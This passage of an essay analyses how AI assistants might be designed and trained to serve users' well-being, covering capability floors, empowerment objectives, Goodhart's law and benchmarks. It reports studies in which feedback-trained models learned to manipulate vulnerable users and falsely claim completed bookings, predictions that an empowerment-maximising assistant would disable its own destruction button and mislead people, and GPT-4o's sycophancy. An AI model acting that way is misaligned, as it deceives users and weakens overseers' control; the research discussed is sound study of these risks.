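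Plan B is also how Ana lives now, with a job, a course and no overtime. Her present life does not meet a floor of 0.50, so an assistant required to bring her above that floor could not leave her life as it is. It makes more sense to forbid the assistant from pushing her below the floor, and to handle someone who is already below it separately. No plan meets a floor above 0.60, so the operator needs another rule for that case.

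### London and Heidari's model

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives the most detailed formal account of such a floor. It extends Sen's notation to describe when an AI system benefits the people it affects. The letter c describes the person here, rather than goods as in Sen's own formula.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| x | Resources she has or can get | Wages, savings, a place on the course, the assistant itself |
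| c | Her personal characteristics | Health, stamina, what she has already learned |
| s | Social conditions | Bus routes, the school's rules, her employer's habits |
| f | A way of using her resources | Spending Thursday evening in class |
| b = f(x; s, c) | The resulting bundle of functionings | Studying, earning her basic wage, sleeping seven hours |
| Q | All the bundles she could reach | Every workable combination of study, work and rest |
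| Q* | The bundles in Q that meet every basic threshold | The combinations that leave her healthy, housed, educated and so on |
| M | The best bundles in Q by her own considered values | The lives she has most reason to want |

Both c and s describe conversion factors; London and Heidari added s as a separate term for social conditions. If an older woman wants to read more, an assistant that ordered her large-print books would change x, while a new bus line to the library would change s. Either might help, and which of them ought to change is an ethical question.

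The model rates each bundle in Q on a list of basic capabilities, and Q* contains the bundles that meet the threshold for every capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of ten. The thresholds are the same for everyone, except when a severe disability prevents a person from reaching one of them.

M depends on the person's own goals, and the model rates each bundle separately on each goal. Suppose someone cares about her career and her family, and could have lives that rate 8 and 4, 5 and 7, or 5 and 4 on those goals. The third life is excluded from M because it is no better than either of the others on any goal and worse on one. The other two both belong to M, and the model doesn't rank them. London and Heidari leave them unranked deliberately. They object that Sen's version, which gave every life a single value, assumes everything in a life can be traded against everything else.

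They also separate considered values from passing preferences, and M uses only considered values. Picking a pencil on a whim does no harm, but they think someone who makes a momentous choice on a whim that conflicts with her considered values has suffered a breakdown in her agency.

### Two conditions, and two kinds of benefit

London and Heidari then state two conditions that any interaction with a person must meet to be morally permissible. They use "interaction" to mean anything another person or an AI system does that changes her resources, characteristics or social conditions.

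Condition 1: if Q* contained at least one bundle before the interaction, it must still contain at least one afterwards.

Condition 2 requires that, for every life in M before the interaction, she can afterwards reach one that is at least as good on each of her goals.

Condition 1 is a deliberately weak capability floor. An interaction can remove most of the lives in Q* and still meet the condition, provided that at least one remains. London and Heidari allow this because people often give up some options for something they value more. If the person is already below the floor and Q* is empty, others must at least avoid worsening her access to basic capabilities.

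Condition 2 covers losses that don't take a person below the floor. London and Heidari describe a person who sees a job only as a way to make money and is happiest camping and fishing. Suppose an assistant signed her up for a well-paid job with no free weekends. She might still be healthy, educated and secure, which would satisfy Condition 1, but she would have lost the life she most wanted. Both conditions are necessary, but an interaction can satisfy both and still be wrong.

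An interaction can avoid wronging a person without benefiting her. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only improves a person's options as judged by her everyday preferences, as when a smart speaker lets someone play music without picking up a phone. A benefit is meaningful if it improves her access to basic capabilities, above all by lifting her over a threshold she couldn't reach before, or if it improves the best lives open to her, as judged by her considered values. A system that finds people under collapsed buildings provides the first kind of meaningful benefit. One that builds a web page for the owner of a small business may provide the second, if the business is central to her plans. The distinction also matters commercially, because almost any product gives somebody a weak benefit, and a seller can easily let buyers expect more.

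Once someone is above every threshold, London and Heidari judge further benefits by that person's values rather than by the list. An assistant built on their model would therefore make sure Ana had a way to live above the thresholds, and beyond that it would help with what she cares about rather than keep pushing her health or education higher.

### A floor under what she does or under what she could do

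The calculation with Ana's scores applied the floor to functionings, since it used the education and income she is expected to end up with. With a threshold of 0.50 or 0.35, that floor blocks plan A because she would stop studying. Condition 1 applies the floor to capabilities, so it permits plan A at the same thresholds as long as Ana could later go back to a life that meets them.

That life has to meet all the thresholds together. Suppose the floor is 0.35 and the school will take her back next term. She could then return to plan B, whose lowest score is 0.40, so plan A is permissible. At a floor of 0.50, plan B isn't enough, because her income would be too low. The assistant would have to check that something like plan C, with the slower course and half the overtime, would still be open to her. That depends on her employer as well as the school, because she couldn't use a place at the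 school if she had to work overtime every evening.

Condition 1 requires only that a set isn't empty, so the assistant can check it by finding one member, without listing every life Ana could lead. Before it cancels anything, it could write to the school and ask whether she can come back, on which evenings and at what price. Condition 2 is much more demanding, since it covers all her best achievable lives and depends on values that the assistant can only estimate.

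Unlike a floor under functionings, a floor under capabilities distinguishes fasting from starving. But an operator can observe whether someone is studying much more easily than whether she could study. Someone with adapted preferences may have an open place on a course and never seriously consider taking it. A present-biased person may intend each term to return to her course the next term. Each postponement satisfies Condition 1 because her place is still open, even if she has not gone back after ten years.

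### What the model leaves out

London and Heidari describe a person at the moment of the interaction. They hold her characteristics and values fixed and leave changes in values to later work. They acknowledge that people change over longer periods, and give the example of an adult who gains a new ability by learning to read a second language.

This is a serious gap for an assistant that acts over months. A course is meant to change what Ana can do, and it may also change what she wants. Judged by her current values, she may lose nothing she cares about by leaving. If she finished the course, she might judge differently, and the model doesn't specify whether her current or later values should count. Because it considers only a single moment, the model also misses gradual losses. An assistant could remove one option after another, and Condition 1 would rule out only the step that removed the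 last acceptable life.

London and Heidari say they do not currently intend for anyone to automate compliance with their model in code, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties for anyone who tries. They wrote it to give engineers and ethicists a shared vocabulary for designing systems. An operator who built Condition 1 into an assistant would go beyond what they recommend and would have to supply most of the content, including the thresholds, which appear in the model only as symbols.

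Their floor also concerns the rudimentary abilities that people need to form any plan of life. Someone who can read, holds a job and has a home is unlikely to fall below that level because she leaves an evening course. If the thresholds are as basic as London and Heidari intend, their floor would probably permit plan A even if the school had no place for Ana later. Floors of 0.35 and 0.50 on her education score help show how the rule works, but they express a view about how much education a good life needs. A truly basic floor would not affect most requests, but it would matter for rare and drastic ones, such as emptying a pension or letting health insurance lapse.

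### A considered plan that falls below the floor

People sometimes want a life below the floor, and not by mistake. In London and Heidari's notation, some members of M can lie outside Q*. They give the example of people who find their work so fulfilling that they choose longer hours than they have to, and argue that respect for such people counts against making them take time off. But they think society can reasonably take steps to prohibit social activities as dangerous as climbing steep mountains without safety gear. If the prohibition is for the climbers' own good, it has to pass London and Heidari's tests for justified paternalism.

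The main distinction in capability theories is between people who choose to live below a threshold and people who have no alternative. A woman who works every evening because she loves it can stop. If she would lose her home by stopping, her situation is a wrong that someone ought to put right, even though she works the same hours.

The woman who loves her work poses no problem for Condition 1, because a life above the thresholds is still open to her. A plan that would permanently rule out such a life is harder. Suppose a user decides, after years of thought, to give her home and savings to a religious community and live under its rule. If she could never afford to leave, an assistant that made the transfer would empty Q* and violate Condition 1. But this life is one of the best open to her by her own considered values, so an assistant that froze her account to prevent the transfer would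 violate Condition 2.

The two conditions still allow the assistant to decline. A refusal leaves her resources, characteristics and circumstances unchanged, so by London and Heidari's definition it isn't an interaction and breaks neither condition. She can go to the bank herself, and the assistant may not obstruct her.

That answer is reasonable for someone who can easily act without the assistant, but poor for a user who can't manage a bank's website or a trip to the branch, because for her a refusal is almost the same as a veto. Relying on a system for important tasks makes people vulnerable to its refusals, just as London and Heidari observe that it makes them vulnerable to its faults.

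One could argue that Condition 1 shouldn't apply when the assistant only carries out a user's own decision to empty the set. The floor would then restrain only what an assistant does unasked, so it would never protect users from their own requests. London and Heidari's definitions leave open whether the floor should cover such requests, so an operator has to decide.

### Keeping options open

Unlike the maximising rule and the floor, the option rule tries to do without a list of things that matter. It grew out of empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to measure how far an agent's actions can affect its future. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned it into a method of assistance, in which the assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment without trying to work out what she wants.

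The definition uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

S is the state of the world some steps from now and A is the person's sequence of actions. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose those actions. If four doors lead reliably to four different rooms, H(S) can be as high as 2 bits and knowing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the doors open and close at random whatever she does, the outcome is still uncertain but doesn't depend on her actions, so her empowerment is zero.

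Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. The robot opens two doors that lead to different places, since opening the rest would not let the person reach anywhere new.

They then simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move, and compared their method with an assistant that guesses the person's goal from her movements. In one test, blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid. When the guessing assistant had two candidate goals and one was correct, it succeeded in all 100 trials and she needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither was correct, it succeeded in only 55% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the square she wanted to reach, and she then waited beside it and gave no further clue. The assistant that maximised empowerment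 succeeded every time, though she needed 4.8 steps, so it was safer than guessing when the candidate goals might all be wrong.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code, and believe they were the first to train such a model this way. When a programmer types something anyone could have predicted, her actions have little effect on what comes next. The researchers therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To do this, they took programs that people had written and chose the longest continuation to which another language model assigned a high enough probability.

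In a trial with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer of them. This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can help by doing less. But the trial was small and covered only coding, and the researchers judged success by what the programmers preferred and accepted at the time. An assistant for Ana might fill in the school's forms and let her decide whether to cancel, though nobody has shown that empowerment can identify the important decisions in a person's life as it does in a program.

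### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham replace the measure of influence with one that refers to goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power, in bits, as

power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

Each C is her chance of reaching one goal if she tries, with a small deduction for delay, and the sum covers a wide set of possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. With the suggested value of ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives her log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses puts four outcomes within reach, each with a chance of one half, so she has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

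More options aren't always better, because the formula uses what a person is likely to achieve rather than what is theoretically open to her. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably she picks the action that serves her goal. With ζ = 2, that is about 6 options when β = 2 and about 19 when β = 3.

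Their assistant would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time, and the assistant starts again whenever her answers disagree. With a 1% deduction for each step of delay, their formula puts her chance of getting what she wants at 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. It should therefore ask Ana once whether she wants to cancel, and cancel if she confirms. This protects her from slips, but not from a firm request based on bad information.

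Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. Heitzig and Potham expect such an assistant to let people pause it, but usually to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help them reach more goals. It would also withhold the means of self-harm from a person unless it judged her very unlikely to use them, so it would sometimes override her wishes even though it doesn't favour some of her goals over others.

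They support these predictions with proofs about very simple situations and with informal argument. Their only experiment used a small grid, where a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a simulated person's way. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people.

### Are all options worth the same?

Suppose Ana has left her course and can reach any of four goals with certainty, which gives her 2 bits of power. If the assistant arranges for the school to hold her place, she can reach five goals and has 2.32 bits. If it instead signs her up for free trials of four streaming services, she can reach eight goals and has 3 bits. An assistant that chose the option with the most bits would sign her up for the streaming trials.

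The example is crude, but it follows from a principle that Heitzig and Potham openly adopt. They hold that power depends on how many goals a person can reach and how reliably, regardless of which goals they are. London and Heidari reject this way of thinking. They attribute to Danaher and Sætra the view that any additional option increases a person's moral freedom, and reply that an option can be too trivial to improve her life. In their terms, the streaming trials enlarge Q but leave Q* and M unchanged.

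Defenders of counting can answer that the total includes what a person could do later. A qualification may make dozens of further goals achievable over the years, while a streaming trial adds none, so an assistant that counts later goals would hold the place at the school after all. This answer works for many goods, such as health, savings and education, which are valuable largely because they lead to other things.

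Keeping people's options open doesn't work as a goal when it comes to commitments. People who have a child, take over a family farm or spend twenty years on one instrument often end up with fewer options, and many of them consider these the best decisions they ever made. An assistant that tried to keep people's options open would always have a reason to steer them away from such choices.

The obvious fix is to give some goals more weight than others. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could start out neutral between goals and gradually learn which ones a person has. As it learned, it would become more like an ordinary assistant that infers what people want, with the usual risk of inferring wrongly. London and Heidari's fix is a list of basic capabilities. Heitzig and Potham object that such a list is hard to compile and that an assistant would need a deep understanding of human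 life to apply it. They are right about the difficulty, but an assistant without such a list can distinguish a course from a free trial only by counting what each leads to.

Preserving people's options can also serve as a constraint on an assistant. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could pursue some other aim as long as people's long-term power never falls below its starting level. They warn that such an assistant may find no permissible action, and they study only assistants whose aim is to raise power. A looser constraint might be enough for Ana. The assistant would do what she asked, but would first look for a reversible way to do it, such as suspending her enrolment instead of cancelling it.

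### One person's options at another's expense

Ana's assistant might claim every overtime shift as soon as her employer posts it. This would give her more options but leave fewer for colleagues who relied on the extra pay, none of whom had agreed to deal with her assistant.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in simulations of a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then measured whether the bystander had less control over what happened than with an assistant that moved at random. They used 100 random layouts for each level of ability, and the table gives the share in which the bystander lost control.

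| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another it left the bystander shut in a corner, because letting the bystander out did nothing for the user. The assistant that inferred goals and could freeze people had the worst figure, so empowerment was, if anything, the less harmful aim here. The empowerment assistant still reduced the bystander's control in more than a quarter of layouts at every level of ability. These results show that an assistant can harm others without aiming to, because its objective leaves them out. The worlds are tiny and the people simulated, so the percentages don't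 predict how often real assistants would do this.

One remedy is to count everyone's empowerment, not just the user's. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's, the bystander gained control in 52% of the layouts where they had previously lost it, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the method gives no way to decide how much weight each person should get.

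Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that strongly favours the person with the fewest options. Each person with I bits of power adds 2^(−ξI) to a total that the assistant tries to keep small, and a higher ξ gives more protection to the weakest. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, meaning a choice between two goals, they each add ½ and the total is 1. If the assistant then removes one person's last choice, that person alone adds 1, so the total exceeds 1 and no gain in the other person's power can make up for the loss. To give one person the same protection against gains to ten others, ξ would have to be about 3.5.

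London and Heidari apply their conditions to everyone a system meaningfully affects, including people who never use it. Under Condition 1, Ana's assistant could look for shifts on her behalf as long as it left each of her colleagues some way to live above the basic thresholds. The operator would not have to weigh Ana's interests against theirs. But Condition 1 would protect the colleagues only from severe losses, and the assistant would usually know too little about their lives to foresee such a loss.

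## What happens to a well-being measure when a system is trained to raise it?

An assistant that ranks Ana's three plans by their average score uses a well-being measure once, and can do no more harm than the worst plan would. Training applies the measure repeatedly, and the system shifts towards whatever raises the score, including methods that the measure's designers did not anticipate.

### Goodhart's law

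Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Part of the mechanism is plain statistics. Suppose an assistant estimates how much each of many plans would improve Ana's life, and each estimate contains some error:

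score = true value + error

If values and errors both follow bell curves around zero, with variances V and E, then

expected true value = score × V ÷ (V + E)

When V and E are equal, a plan that scores 2 is worth only 1 on average. The highest-scoring plan ranks first partly because the assistant overestimated it, and the overestimate grows as the assistant searches more plans. Choosing that plan is still better than choosing at random, so up to this point using the measure does no harm, though it brings less benefit than the score indicates.

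Training a system to raise a well-being measure can cause harm if the score can rise without the person's life improving. People with more schooling tend to be healthier, but enrolling Ana in the easiest course that counts may raise her years of schooling without improving her health. The relation between a measure and well-being may also no longer hold outside its usual range. An extra hour of sleep helps someone who sleeps five hours a night, but probably not someone who sleeps ten. Other people may also exploit the measure. For example, a college could start handing out certificates once it learned that assistants favour them. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish these three cases and a fourth, statistical one in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

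In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained an assistant to score highly on a smaller model. The assistant's score from the smaller model kept rising, but its score from the large model rose for a time and then fell.

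### Ten hours and four goods

Suppose Ana has ten free hours a week and four things make them worthwhile: study, paid work, exercise and time with her sister. Each is worth the square root of the hours she gives it, so the first hour of anything is worth more than the fifth. Her assistant plans the week, but its score counts only study, work and exercise. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Hours with her sister | Hours on each of the other three | Assistant's score | Total value to Ana |
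|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.24 | 6.24 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.74 | 6.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.20 | 6.20 |
| 0 | 3.33 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

The score rises with every row, so an assistant that maximises it ends up at the last row, where Ana never sees her sister. The first change also raises Ana's well-being, so anyone who checked at that point might reasonably let the assistant continue. Taking away the last hour with her sister does the most harm, raising the score by 0.28 and lowering Ana's well-being by 0.72. Changing the weights on the three scored goods would not protect that hour, because giving it to any of them raises the score.

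Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A system eventually raises a score that depends on only some of these attributes as high as possible. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the score.

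Ana's loss in the table is limited because she can't spend less than zero hours with her sister. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the system will push the person's well-being below any level, however low. This holds for every incomplete score if, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of well-being must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns, as in the table, are a common reason for this condition to hold.

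The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the system optimises without limit and that nobody ever changes its score. An assistant that manages Ana's calendar has limited power, and she can switch it off. Goods also overlap in real life. If evenings with her sister keep Ana healthy, an assistant that counts health has some reason to leave them alone. Still, even a long list of goods leaves something out, so the theorem applies to any measure that an operator is likely to use.

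A measure can also go wrong by counting means as well as ends. Most indices include income, for example, because of what it buys. Suppose Ana values long leaves at 50 points each, and the developer adds 1 point for every month in which her savings are full. If she needs ten years to refill them after a leave, an assistant that lets her take the leave averages about 0.4 points a month. One that always postpones the leave averages 1, because her savings stay full. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can have this effect.

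### Changing the person instead of the life

Ana may rate her life satisfaction higher because her life has improved or because she has come to expect less. A system scored on her ratings is rewarded equally for either change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem formally. Standard models of training use one fixed function R to score each action. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend also on θ, the person's state of mind, which the system's own actions can change. One natural objective adds up what the person thinks at each moment:

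total = R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + …

where a₀, a₁ and so on are the system's actions and θ₀, θ₁ the person's state of mind when each one happens.

In one example, a system can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first batch at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores every later batch at +100. The running total is −100 after one batch, 0 after two and +100 after three. If leaving him alone counts as zero, a system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a believer.

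Using Bob's initial opinions throughout would prevent this, but it would also hold him to any bad opinions he started with. If he was already a believer, the system would keep him one and win him back whenever he began to doubt. In another example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

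Choosing a different time span doesn't remove the problem. A long span gives slow manipulation time to raise the measure, while a short one lets the system ignore delayed harms, such as the trust a site loses when readers click on a misleading headline. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious ones permits a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

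Objective measures have an advantage here because an assistant can't improve Ana's blood pressure readings by talking her into a lower standard. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, an operator who adopts an objective theory of well-being picks one "privileged" scoring function and uses it however the person's views change. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if the function is right, but someone has to choose it, and using it doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. If Ana can refuse a plan, an assistant trained to raise her education score has an incentive to make her want to study. It might do that by giving her good information about careers or by making her feel ashamed of her job.

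### What models learn from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when it can earn approval by doing harm. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs and told others that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

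The training also produced harm that was hard to detect. In one version, only 2% of simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, and in that reasoning it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user. An operator therefore can't treat an assistant's appeals to a person's well-being as evidence that it is serving that person.

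No real users took part, and the researchers built the exploitable feedback into the simulation. They call one of their set-ups unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many real users would do so.

A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered people so much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model's behaviour was much milder than in the simulations, but the kind of feedback was the same.

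Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so training an assistant on it would not reliably teach the assistant to avoid such replies. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

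Personalisation may make influence harder to detect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system slowly shifts what someone wants towards its own objectives, then appears to serve her wishes. This is an argument about a risk, not a finding, but any measure based on Ana's current wishes would fail to detect the shift.

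### Which action deserves the credit?

A developer could avoid relying on momentary approval by training on what happens to people later. Suppose Ana's assistant takes 500 actions over six weeks, and her rating of her life then rises from 6 to 7. The rise may be due to one of those actions, to forty of them, or to something unrelated, such as her brother finding a job. Working out which actions to reward is called the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues explain that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and that training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

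Averaging over many users reduces the noise. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of an assistant, with the usual error rates, a researcher needs about

16 ÷ 0.05² = 6,400

people in each group. If only 62% answer the follow-up, the share who returned for the second wave of the Global Flourishing Study, an operator has to enrol about 10,300 in each. A company with millions of users can do that. But the trial compares one whole assistant with another, and doesn't show which replies to reinforce.

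### Three signals to train on

Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of signal for training an assistant on long-term well-being. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behavior. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once, but hearing it for weeks may keep the user from facing the situation honestly.

The easiest signal to collect is a set of markers that a developer can score in a single reply, such as whether it helps a user live with uncertainty, encourages her to see the other person's side, and comforts her without endorsing her interpretation. Psychologists have linked these markers to well-being, but someone still has to check that they predict better outcomes when they appear in an AI system's replies. They are also easy to fake. A model rewarded for inviting people to see the other side may do so in every reply,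 including replies to someone whose partner hits her.

An approach that takes more work is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from the first part of a conversation. The assistant then gets a score at every step, without waiting weeks for the real outcome. To train the predictor, the developer has to collect real outcomes of conversations with earlier assistants. As training changes the assistant's behaviour, the predictor has to score conversations unlike any it was trained on, and high scores may increasingly reflect its errors, as in Gao's experiment.

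Comparing whole trajectories takes the most resources. The developer waits to see how people fare, then trains the assistant to prefer conversations that ended in less regret or more clarity. The developer doesn't have to work out how much each reply contributed, but does have to follow up with many people over a long time. The comparisons are also between different people, because Ana can't both leave her course and stay on it. If the people whose conversations ended better started with easier problems, the assistant may learn habits that had nothing to do with the outcome. Regret is also a state of mind, so an assistant could reduce it by persuading people that they had chosen well.

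Predicted outcomes bring in a technique called reward shaping, which gives a system extra points on the way to a distant goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The developer assigns each situation s a potential Φ(s), for instance the predicted outcome from there, and adds

bonus = Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

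at each step, with the potential at the end set to zero. (The full formula also allows for discounting.) If the potentials along the way are 5, 6, 4 and finally 0, the bonuses are +1, −2 and −4, which add up to −5. Any other route from the same starting point also adds up to −5. The bonuses guide learning along the way but favour no route over another in the end, so the best behaviour depends entirely on the original goal.

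For the same reason, a developer can't use shaping to decide what the goal should be. If the goal is Ana's income at forty, shaping helps the assistant learn to raise it. Anderson and colleagues write that the long-term objective still has to come from "upstream".

Denton and colleagues identify obstacles that better algorithms would not remove. Researchers who study long-term effects use diaries and repeated interviews, which are hard to run on a large scale. They also struggle to trace an effect to a particular model behaviour, because many other things affect users' lives. The evidence usually arrives after the developers have finished the model, so it rarely affects the training data or objectives. Even methods that train a model on written principles mostly assess single replies.

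Denton and colleagues propose developing ways to turn long-term evidence into training objectives, evaluation metrics and limits on training data, and treating alignment as a balance of several goals over different time spans. They don't want a single fixed conception of long-term welfare to replace people's immediate preferences. Their proposal is more a research programme than a method, because it leaves open how a finding such as the slow loss of expertise among cancer specialists would become a number that can train a model. They accept that some local, qualitative findings will never scale in that way, and think developers should use them in design and governance instead.

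### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Something similar has already happened with recommender systems. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms moved from clicks and views to "long-term value", which the platforms mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. By that measure, a compulsive user is a success. Facebook tried a measure closer to well-being.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would aim to help people have "more meaningful social interactions". Research by the company and academics had linked passive scrolling to lower well-being and exchanges with close friends to higher well-being. Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site.

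Facebook's engineers had to turn the phrase into numbers for the system that ranks posts. The Wall Street Journal used leaked internal documents to describe the result in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5, and a substantial comment for 30, with adjustments for how the people involved were connected. An angry argument could therefore score as high as a conversation between friends. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from about half to 80%.

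The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in 2020, after its data scientists found that posts attracting that emoji were more likely to contain misinformation. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. Facebook could therefore fix part of the score with little downside once someone had found the fault, but this took about three years.

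The documents are a selection that a critic of Facebook leaked, and the company replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before the change. The change was also not a pure test of training on well-being, because Facebook's motives were mixed. According to the Journal, managers had been worried that people were commenting less.

The closest evidence on well-being itself comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), for which Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in autumn 2018. Well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations among those who left, so the site was still slightly bad for these users on average months after it adopted the new score. Nobody ran the same experiment before 2018, so we can't tell whether the new score had made the site better or worse.

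### Benchmarks for flourishing

Researchers can grade a model's replies instead of waiting for outcomes. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,229 questions on seven subjects: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith. Some questions, including ones from professional licensing exams, have correct answers. Others describe a realistic situation and ask for advice, and language models in the role of experts grade the replies. A reply about money can also gain or lose marks for how it bears on character or meaning.

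The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and the models did worst on faith, character and meaning. These results are from July 2025, and most of the developers have since released newer models.

Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven scores with a geometric mean, as the Human Development Index does, but this penalizes lopsided results severely only when a score is close to zero. A model that scores 90 on six subjects and 40 on the seventh gets 80, compared with 83 from an ordinary average. If the seventh score falls to 5, the geometric mean falls to 60 and the ordinary average to 78.

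HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, gives each model about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals, and grades the replies on principles that include respect for the user's attention and long-term well-being. Each model answers the scenarios with its normal settings, with an instruction to put well-being first, and with an instruction to disregard it. Models generally scored higher when told to put well-being first, but about two thirds of the fifteen tested became actively harmful when told to disregard it. Because operators write such instructions, these results suggest that a model's normal score is a poor guide to how it will behave in somebody else's product.

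Both benchmarks grade text, so a good answer about debt earns the same marks whether or not anybody follows it or gets out of debt. In the UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, most people followed the advice but ended up no better off than the control group. Many important effects, such as those of repeated reassurance, also build up over time. Hilliard and colleagues also leave out whether a model refers people to a human expert when it should, which may be the most useful thing it does for a person in serious trouble. To link these scores to well-being, researchers would have to show that people who use high-scoring models fare better than those who use low-scoring ones.

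Goodhart's law applies again when developers train a model on a benchmark. When Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to their models' training, the models scored better on safety tests but still gave much the same harmful advice to the users who rewarded it.

### Engagement and approval are gamed too

Defenders of well-being measures can fairly answer that every alternative has these problems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects evidence that people rate replies higher for qualities they were not asked to judge. For example, reward models trained on human judgements favour longer replies, and people overestimate how factual assertive replies are. An operator that rejects a well-being measure because systems can game it will probably train on ratings or engagement instead, which systems are known to game.

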